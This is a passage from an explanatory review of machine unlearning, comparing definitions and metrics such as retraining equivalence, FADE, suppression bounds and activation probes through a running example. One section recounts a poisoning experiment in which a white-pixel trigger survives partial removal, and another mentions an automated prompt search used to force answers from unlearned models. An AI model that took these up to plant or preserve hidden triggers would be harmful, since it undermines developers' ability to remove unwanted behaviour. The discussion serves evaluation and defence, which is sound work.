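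TOFU did not detect this because it scores a paraphrase of the right answer. When Cho and colleagues scored the original wording instead, the forget quality dropped to −31.05. A test on two sets of 40 ratios cannot go below about −22.7, so that figure must come from more data or a different calculation. A score of −5.03 is still a clear fail, but the improvement could be mistaken for progress, and the model's answers alone show that it was not.

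Cho and colleagues propose to compare everything the two models might write. Their measure, FADE, draws 100 answers per question from each model and checks how probable the other model finds them:

$$\text{FADE} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_r}\left[\log \frac{p_r(x)}{p_u(x)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_u}\left[\log \frac{p_u(x)}{p_r(x)}\right]$$

where p_r is the retrained model and p_u the unlearned one. Identical models score 0. If we count only two possible replies, "Tromsø" and anything else, Mara Lind's untouched model scores 0.27 and the one after gradient ascent 3.2. The silent model's score is infinite, because the retrained model often gives an answer that the silent one never would.

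On TOFU, many unlearned models were further from the retrained model by this measure than the original model was, even as their forget quality improved.

Image generators have a similar problem. The benchmark UnlearnCanvas tests whether a model has forgotten an artistic style by using a classifier to check whether its pictures still look like that style. Two methods scored 98 and 100 per cent on this test. Cho and colleagues also trained models without the benchmark's Van Gogh pictures. When prompted for Van Gogh, these models produced a consistent style of their own, with browns, blues and wavy backgrounds, whatever the random seed. The unlearned models produced a mixture of styles or no particular style. Both results pass the test, because the classifier only checks whether the pictures look like Van Gogh.

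### Can anyone trust the scores?

Multiple-choice tests also have weaknesses. A model that always picks option A gets about a quarter of the questions right if the correct options are evenly spread, whatever it knows. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) retested 12 methods on WMDP's subjects with open-ended questions and checked whether each answer implied the correct one. The results suggest that some methods damage a model's writing more than its multiple-choice accuracy shows.

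Tests can also make unlearning look worse than it is. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that some tests introduce substantial new information into the model, which may reteach it what it had lost. If a tester fine-tunes Mara Lind's model on text that includes document B, and "Tromsø" comes back, the model may have learned it from the test. They also find that many evaluations rely on spurious correlations. They recommend that a test add as little information as possible and account for the task people will use the model for.

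In *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker and colleagues (2024) attack particular methods to show how features shared by many benchmarks can produce misleading signs of progress. They also say that a fully comprehensive benchmark would be extremely hard to build.

*OpenUnlearning* (2025) collects benchmarks, methods and metrics in one software repository. It compares eight methods on ten metrics and also evaluates the metrics themselves. It releases all the models it tested, so a researcher with a better metric can apply it to them without repeating the unlearning.

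### In defence of testing outputs

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generative Model Unlearning* that retraining equivalence is the wrong standard for generative models. Retraining usually takes too much compute to provide a reference. Having parameters close to the retrained model's is neither necessary nor sufficient to keep a model from producing the target. Because the target can survive in paraphrases and associations, they want to know whether the model avoids it under many kinds of prompt.

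Retraining a model to get a reference is a serious obstacle for a company with a frontier model, but less of one for a benchmark. TOFU and MUSE obtained their reference models by repeating a short fine-tuning run without the text to be forgotten. Such a benchmark can't show whether a method that works on recently fine-tuned text will also work on text from the original training.

The point about parameters is correct, but it doesn't count against every comparison with a retrained model. Yoon and colleagues' definition allows the distance to be measured between the models' behaviours, and both forget quality and FADE compare what the models would generate.

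The last point is the strongest. If Mara Lind wants strangers not to learn her birthplace, the silent model is the best of the four, and a metric should rank it first.

An output test for suppression still has to be hard to pass, and Li, Pan and colleagues did more than count right answers. They trained linear classifiers on the activations of their unlearned models to see whether the correct options could still be identified, and these did only slightly better than chance. On 122 biology questions that they had judged too sensitive to publish, accuracy was similar to that on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. They also ran an automated search for prompts that would force an answer. It succeeded within 50 steps on the original version of a 34-billion-parameter model, while the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500. They tried this on only one question from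 each of two fields, so it is weak evidence about what a determined attacker could do. A model that had merely never studied virology would not write gibberish, but that hardly matters for the purpose of WMDP.

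## Which definitions have been proposed instead?

A model that never says "Tromsø" ranks best at forgetting when judged by how few right answers it gives, but worst when judged by how closely it matches the retrained model. Since 2024, several groups of researchers have proposed ways to resolve this conflict. One group still defines unlearning as equivalence to a retrained model and wants every other aim to be called something else. Another changes which data must be left out of the retraining. The rest drop the comparison with a retrained model and base their definitions on outputs, datasets or internal activations.

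### Keeping the word for retraining equivalence

Yoon and colleagues make the most conservative proposal. They would speak of machine unlearning only if the developer has named an exact forget set F and the result satisfies

$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(U(A(D), F, D),\; A(D \setminus F)\big) \le \tau$$

Dist, which the developer has to state, is a distance between the two distributions, and τ is the tolerance. The distance can compare the models' parameters or their outputs, and the ε and δ of certified removal are one choice among many. The definition is only as strict as the distance the developer picks. Suppose Mara Lind's developer compares only the probability of "Tromsø" and sets τ to 0.05. After a request to delete document A, any model that gives "Tromsø" a probability between 0.65 and 0.75 passes, even if it differs from the retrained model on every other question.

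Yoon and colleagues sort everything else by what it is meant to achieve:

- *suppression*, for gradient ascent, NPO and other methods that make chosen replies less likely;
- *obfuscation*, for methods that scramble activations to make a model unreliable on a subject;
- *editing*, for methods that replace one claim with another;
- *alignment*, for training a model to refuse or to answer "I don't know";
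- *inference-time interventions*, for filters and prompts that leave the parameters alone.

These categories overlap, since a developer can combine several methods in one system. Under this scheme, WMDP is a test of suppression, and Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter experiment was editing because it taught the model neutral substitutes.

The definitions differ in whether the training data or a policy determines the goal of unlearning. "Forget how to make bombs" could mean blocking step-by-step instructions or blocking much of chemistry. "Forget Stephen King", one of RWKU's tasks, could cover his biography, his novels, quotations from them or discussion of the film versions. Someone has to decide how much each request covers, and different companies could reasonably make different decisions.

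One objection is that a retrained model may not be what anybody wants. If the developer deletes all four documents about Mara Lind's birthplace, the retrained model might confidently name another city because it no longer has the evidence. Yoon and colleagues accept this. They define unlearning by the influence of data, not the truth of the model's answers, so a developer who wants the model to admit ignorance must also train it to do that.

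### Untraining and unlearning

Triantafillou and colleagues start from a distinction in learning theory. Training reduces a model's error on a finite dataset. Learning reduces its error on the whole population of cases from which the dataset came, and a model that overfits has trained without learning much. They propose two words for the two reversals. Let S be the examples that a developer hands to the algorithm, and let S_full be all the examples in the training data that show a certain concept or behaviour, so that S is part of S_full. Then

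$$\text{untraining:} \quad U(A(D), S, D) \approx A(D \setminus S)$$

$$\text{unlearning:} \quad U(A(D), S, D) \approx A(D \setminus S_{\text{full}})$$

where ≈ means that the two distributions are hard to tell apart. Untraining is retraining equivalence under a new name. Unlearning has to generalise from the given examples to others that nobody has pointed out, much as learning does.

They illustrate this with a dataset of simple shapes, all of which the original model classifies correctly. The forget set contains two circles and a star. After perfect untraining, the model still classifies the two circles correctly, because the dataset contains several other circles, but it misclassifies the star, because few other stars remain. After perfect unlearning of "being a circle or a star", it misclassifies every circle and star, including those outside the forget set, but still classifies the other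 shapes correctly. The illustration assumes that a model never trained on circles will misclassify all of them.

In this vocabulary, privacy requests and the deletion of mislabelled examples or particular copyrighted texts call for untraining. Removing dangerous knowledge, an artistic style or a hidden trigger calls for unlearning. The two coincide if S already contains every example of the concept. They differ most when the model has memorised none of the examples in S, because untraining then leaves the model unchanged while unlearning may require large changes. *Forgetting-MarI*, an unlearning method for language models, aims at something close to untraining, removing only the information that the forget set adds to the retained data.

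Now suppose that Mara Lind hands over only document A. Untraining should leave the probability of "Tromsø" at 0.7. If she also finds document B, it should be 0.4, and if she finds all four, 0.02. Under the definition of unlearning, document A alone should be enough, but the target depends on the concept. If the concept is "statements of Mara Lind's birthplace", S_full consists of A and B, and the target is 0.4. If it is "everything from which a model could learn her birthplace", S_full has all four documents, and the target is 0.02. The algorithm receives the same input in both cases, so it cannot meet both targets. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that a partial forget set does not determine the concept. Somebody must add that information, and it is doubtful whether document D, which doesn't mention her, is an "example" of the concept.

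They call their definition a sketch and name two further limits. A developer may be unable to list S_full, in which case nobody can train the reference model. Some capabilities also have no natural S_full. For example, an image model's ability to detect edges may come from nearly every picture it trained on, so retraining without those pictures would leave no model to compare with. In language models, the texts researchers use as forget sets may not come from the training data, which few outsiders have seen.

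### When a developer finds only some of the bad data

An experiment on manipulated data shows that the difference matters in practice. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu et al., 2024) considers a developer who discovers after training that someone has tampered with the dataset. The developer inspects a random sample and finds some of the tampered examples, but not all.

In their first test, they turned a few pixels white in the bottom right corner of 500 images, 1 per cent of CIFAR-10's training set, and gave all 500 the same label. A model trained on this data assigns that label to any picture with the white pixels. They then retrained the model without the tampered images that the developer had found. Even when the developer had found 80 per cent of them, the remaining 100 were enough to maintain the effect. The retrained model was therefore still open to attack, even though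 it met the standard of retraining equivalence perfectly.

The second test swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs. Here retraining helped steadily more as the developer found more of the wrong labels. Other unlearning methods, most of which imitate retraining, had similar trouble when the developer knew only some of the data to remove.

One method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, did generalise. It shrinks parameters that matter much more for the forget set than for the retain set. It removed the white-pixel trigger when the developer had found only 10 per cent of the tampered images, but accuracy on other CIFAR-10 images fell by about 9 percentage points. It did not help at all with the swapped labels. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues found a likely reason in the parameters. For the trigger, a few parameters were up to 800 times as important for the forget set as for the retain set,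 while for the swapped labels none reached 200 times. A narrow trick seems to depend on a few parameters that an algorithm can find from a handful of examples, while confusion between cats and dogs is spread across more of them.

This is good evidence that untraining and unlearning need different algorithms, at least for image classifiers. It is weaker evidence that unlearning is feasible, because no method passed both tests. The developer's sample was also random and therefore representative, whereas a publisher looking for copies of an article will mostly find the obvious ones. A method that generalises from those may miss the paraphrases.

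### Removal, suppression and five mismatches

Bogen and colleagues offer a framework for judging claims instead of a new formula. Having separated removal from suppression, they list five places where people expect one thing from unlearning and get another:

| Mismatch | Where it causes trouble |
|---|---|
| Suppressing outputs does not replace removing data | A law may explicitly require removal, and a filter leaves the data's influence in the model |
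| Removing data does not guarantee suppression | A model retrained without a studio's pictures may still draw its character |
| A model is not the same as its outputs | A user can add facts to a prompt from which the model infers someone's state of health |
| A model is not the same as the uses of its outputs | Someone can put harmless-looking text to a malicious use |
| Unlearning has unintended effects | Removing some facts can change the answers to seemingly unrelated questions |

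The suitable method depends on the purpose. If a dataset contains illegal material, such as images of child sexual abuse, removal may be necessary, though even that may not be sufficient. If a copyright holder complains about outputs, the aim is suppression, but no program can reliably decide what counts as too similar, because United States courts ask whether two works are "substantially similar", which is a subjective judgement. Copying a colour scheme may be a problem with one work and not with another. A close imitation may also be lawful if it is a parody.

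When the goal is safety, the fourth mismatch limits what any change to a model can achieve. Bogen and colleagues compare generative models to the personal computer, which people can use to commit fraud or to write a Broadway musical. No technical method can anticipate every use, so they want judges and policymakers to ask for reasonable best efforts and to expect imperfect results.

The framework helps identify claims that don't follow, but it contains no threshold. A regulator who accepts all five points still has to decide how often a model may reveal Mara Lind's birthplace.

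### Writing suppression down

Feng, Zhang and colleagues, who reject retraining equivalence for generative models, show where such a threshold would go. Let x be a prompt, y a reply and P the model after unlearning. A scoring rule h gives each reply a number between 0 and 1 according to how clearly it contains the target. The developer also lists collections of prompts, such as direct questions, translations and paraphrases. Suppression then requires that

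$$\max_{\Pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \Pi}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid x)}\,[h(x, y)] \le \epsilon$$

where Π runs over those collections. The maximum makes the worst collection count. Suppose that the model names Tromsø as Mara Lind's birthplace in 1 per cent of replies to direct questions, 2 per cent of replies in French and 30 per cent of replies to quiz clues. The average is 11 per cent, but the score is 30.

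Among the models that pass, the developer should prefer one that behaves much like the original elsewhere and takes little effort to produce. Feng, Zhang and colleagues suggest giving extra weight to neighbouring questions, where unlearning most often goes too far. In this case, a neighbouring question could be which hospitals are in Tromsø.

This definition needs neither a forget set nor a retrained model, so a company can apply it to a frontier model. However, someone has to choose every part of it, because the training data doesn't determine whether ε should be 0.02 or 0.001, or whether the list of prompts should include quiz clues. A model that passes at 0.02 also differs from one retrained without the four documents, even though both name Tromsø equally rarely. The retrained model lacks document D's statement about the hospital, which the suppressed model should have kept.

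Feng, Zhang and colleagues' definition uses the original model as its point of comparison, so it conflicts with retraining equivalence over derived capabilities. If a model learned to solve harder mathematical problems from stolen reasoning traces, their definition requires unlearning to preserve that skill unless the developer includes it in the target, while retraining equivalence requires unlearning to remove it.

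### Moving a dataset away from a domain

Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Unlearning*, address requests to remove a whole domain, such as toxic comments. They represent the unwanted domain as a probability distribution p₁ and the data to keep as another, p₂. The developer edits the dataset until its distribution p satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_1 \,\|\, p) \ge \alpha, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p_2 \,\|\, p) \le \varepsilon$$

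The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly the second distribution predicts data from the first. The distribution of the edited data should predict the unwanted domain badly and the wanted one well. The ε here is unrelated to the ε of certified removal.

For two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, the divergence is half the squared distance between their averages. Suppose a dataset holds 1,000 unwanted values that average 0 and 1,000 wanted values that average 2, and the developer summarises whatever is left by a single bell curve of the same width. The results depend on which values the developer deletes:

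| Unwanted values deleted | Average of the remaining data | Divergence from unwanted | Divergence from wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 500 at random | 1.33 | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| The 500 farthest from 2 | 1.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 |
| All | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |

Deleting the 500 most distinctive values achieves much more than deleting 500 at random. For bell curves, Allouah and colleagues also derive the best possible trade-off. To exceed the divergence K = KL(p₁‖p₂) that complete deletion gives, the developer must accept a loss of at least

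$$\varepsilon = \left(\sqrt{\alpha} - \sqrt{K}\right)^2$$

In the example, K is 2. Raising α to 4.5 requires shifting the average from 2 to 3, past the wanted data, and accepting an ε of 0.5.

Allouah and colleagues tested selective deletion on real data by retraining classifiers. To halve a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on cats, they had to delete 80 per cent of the cat pictures at random, but only 50 per cent if they chose the most distinctive ones. Accuracy on the other nine classes stayed at around 82 per cent. By contrast, a classifier's ability to recognise profane comments hardly changed until about 80 per cent of them were deleted, whichever ones the researchers picked. *Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal*, a later version of the paper, reports strong effects from deleting 15 to 82 per cent less data than removing the whole domain would require.

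The approach edits the data, which benefits every model later trained on it. It also helps decide which examples to put in the forget set, a question that retraining equivalence leaves open. But halving a model's accuracy on cats is modest forgetting, and the theoretical bound can guarantee nothing. Allouah and colleagues prove that a predictor trained on the edited data does worse on the unwanted domain than the best possible predictor, by at least α − δ₁, where δ₁ is the divergence between the inputs alone. If toxic comments use unusual words, but those words relate to the labels in the same way everywhere, the inputs account for the entire divergence and the bound is no higher than zero.

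Pandey and Kulkarni (2026), in *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions*, replace the two divergences with statistical tests. Someone sees a data point and has to guess whether it came from the edited data or from one of the original domains. Each false-alarm rate has a lowest possible miss rate, and the developer sets limits on the whole curve these rates form. For example, a developer could require that the best test with 5 per cent false alarms has at most 9 per cent misses when it compares edited with unwanted data, and at least 74 per cent when it compares edited with wanted data. These figures correspond to bell curves whose averages are three and one standard deviations apart, respectively. The new definition implies the older one, and its limits are easier to interpret. Pandey and Kulkarni also show that both random and selective deletion fall short of the best theoretically possible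 trade-off.

Neither version works for Mara Lind's case. Four documents are too few to estimate a distribution, and a dataset can be far from a domain on average and still contain the one sentence that reveals her birthplace.

### Looking for traces inside the model

*An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning* (Jeon, Jeung and colleagues) uses the term "strong unlearning" for a model that is indistinguishable from a retrained one. Testing a model's outputs alone cannot show that it meets this definition.

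*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) therefore audits the model's activations. It uses a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations on a text whether that text belongs to the forget set. On TOFU and MUSE, probes could still identify forget-set texts after every major unlearning method the paper tested.

To measure how much information survives, they compare the original model's activations B with the unlearned model's activations U. Let Y be 1 if a text belongs to the forget set and 0 if it does not. The information that each set of activations carries about Y then splits into two parts:

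$$I(Y; B) = I_{\text{only } B} + I_{\text{shared}}, \qquad I(Y; U) = I_{\text{only } U} + I_{\text{shared}}$$

They call the part that only the original model has *unlearned knowledge* and the shared part *residual knowledge*. To estimate the shared part, they train one probe on each model and force the two to agree. These are their results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on TOFU, where RMU is the activation-scrambling method published with WMDP:

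| Model | Forget quality | Unlearned knowledge (bits) | Residual knowledge (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| Retrained | 1.00 | – | 0.002 |

NPO and RMU have nearly the same forget quality, but NPO leaves about three times as much residual knowledge. Measuring residual knowledge also helps predict in which models the unlearned knowledge will return. Across three model families, the measure correlated at 0.60 to 0.71 with the success of an attack that fine-tunes the model on harmless data, compared with 0.39 to 0.51 for a strong membership inference attack.

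The figures are rough, though. Every row uses the same original model, so unlearned and residual knowledge should add up to the same total, but the sums range from 0.63 to 0.89 bits. The definition of residual knowledge also leaves out information that only the unlearned model carries. For example, a method that scrambles activations on the forget set may mark those texts in a new way that an auditor could detect, but this mark wouldn't count as residual knowledge.

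Goel, Ritter and Gurevych treat a high score as a red flag because their estimate is a lower bound on residual knowledge. They also suggest that a score near zero could serve as a robust certificate of unlearning, though they acknowledge that their method gives no certified guarantee. A lower bound only weakly supports such a certificate, because the true amount of residual knowledge could be higher. Their experiments cover only English text and fine-tuned models. An auditor needs access to the internals of both models, which a regulator might obtain but Mara Lind could not. The audit also measures membership, so a model retrained without document A should pass it and still name Tromsø.

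*Concept erasure* changes activations instead of measuring them, for example by removing the directions that predict a concept. A concept can be hidden from every linear predictor, which uses a weighted sum of the activations, and still be easy to detect in another way. Suppose a concept is present exactly when two activations, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, have the same sign. Any weighted sum of the two has the same average whether or not the concept is present, but their product is 1 when it is present and −1 when it is absent.

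In image generators, concept erasure usually means preventing the model from drawing something, such as a particular artist's style, and researchers judge it by the pictures the model produces. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that success by this measure doesn't require the model to resemble one retrained without the concept. Allouah and colleagues add that, because the training data are unchanged, the next round of training can bring the concept back.

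### Comparing the proposals

The proposals differ less in strictness than in what they compare the model or dataset with:

| Proposal | Target | Reference | Evidence needed | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow unlearning, or untraining | Influence of listed examples | Model retrained without them | A proof, or a measured distance from the retrained model or a stated stand-in | Requests about particular records or pages |
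| Unlearning a concept | Influence of all its examples, listed or not | Model retrained without any of them | Tests on examples outside the forget set | Poisoned data, artistic styles, hazardous subjects |
| Suppression | Certain outputs | A limit set by policy | Varied and hostile prompts | Leaked facts, copied text, dangerous instructions |
| Distributional unlearning | A domain's presence in the dataset | Samples of unwanted and wanted data | Divergences or statistical tests | Choosing what to delete before retraining |
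| Information audit | Traces of the forget set in activations | The original model | Probes on both models | Checking a developer's claim from inside |
| Concept erasure | A concept in activations or pictures | A class of predictors, or a judge of outputs | A proof for that class, or tests of the pictures | Hiding one attribute or style |

### Who gets to keep the word?

Two of these proposals define "unlearning" in conflicting ways. If a developer retrains a model without document A, Yoon and colleagues would say the developer has unlearned the document, while Triantafillou and colleagues would call this "untraining" and say the developer may not have unlearned anything. The two groups agree on nearly everything else, including that researchers now use "unlearning" for several different problems and therefore use the wrong tests.

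Some would keep "unlearning" as an umbrella term and add qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning". The word is already widely used, so keeping it would avoid a confusing change. Yoon and colleagues call this a reasonable compromise only if each qualifier determines what counts as evidence. Otherwise researchers can promise data unlearning in a paper's introduction and then show only that the model answers fewer questions.

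Triantafillou and colleagues are sceptical of the usual terms, "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning", because it is unclear whether they describe an algorithm's input or its result. An algorithm given three documents may change nothing in the model, remove the influence of those three, or remove a whole subject. All of these are "data unlearning" if the term refers to the input. They accept that a careful reader of one paper would need only that paper's definition of its problem. But they argue that shared terms make it easier to compare results and to find the right algorithm for a new problem.

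A more basic objection is that removing information to satisfy a policy is as much "unlearning" as anything else is. In ordinary language, a model that can no longer give Mara Lind's birthplace has forgotten it, and one that gives it with probability 0.7 has not. Suppression also serves safety and privacy needs, and developers can often do it without the training data. Yoon and colleagues answer that the scope of suppression is a choice, whereas retraining equivalence is defined by an exact list of examples.

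Retraining equivalence also requires judgement. The list of documents to remove and the training procedure determine the reference model, but deciding whether a reprint, a paraphrase or document C belongs on the list is as much a matter of judgement as deciding what counts as bomb-making. The advantage of retraining equivalence is that the list records these decisions in a file that others can inspect. With suppression, the judgement may be spread across the test prompts, a scoring rule and a threshold, and a developer who publishes only the score discloses none of them.
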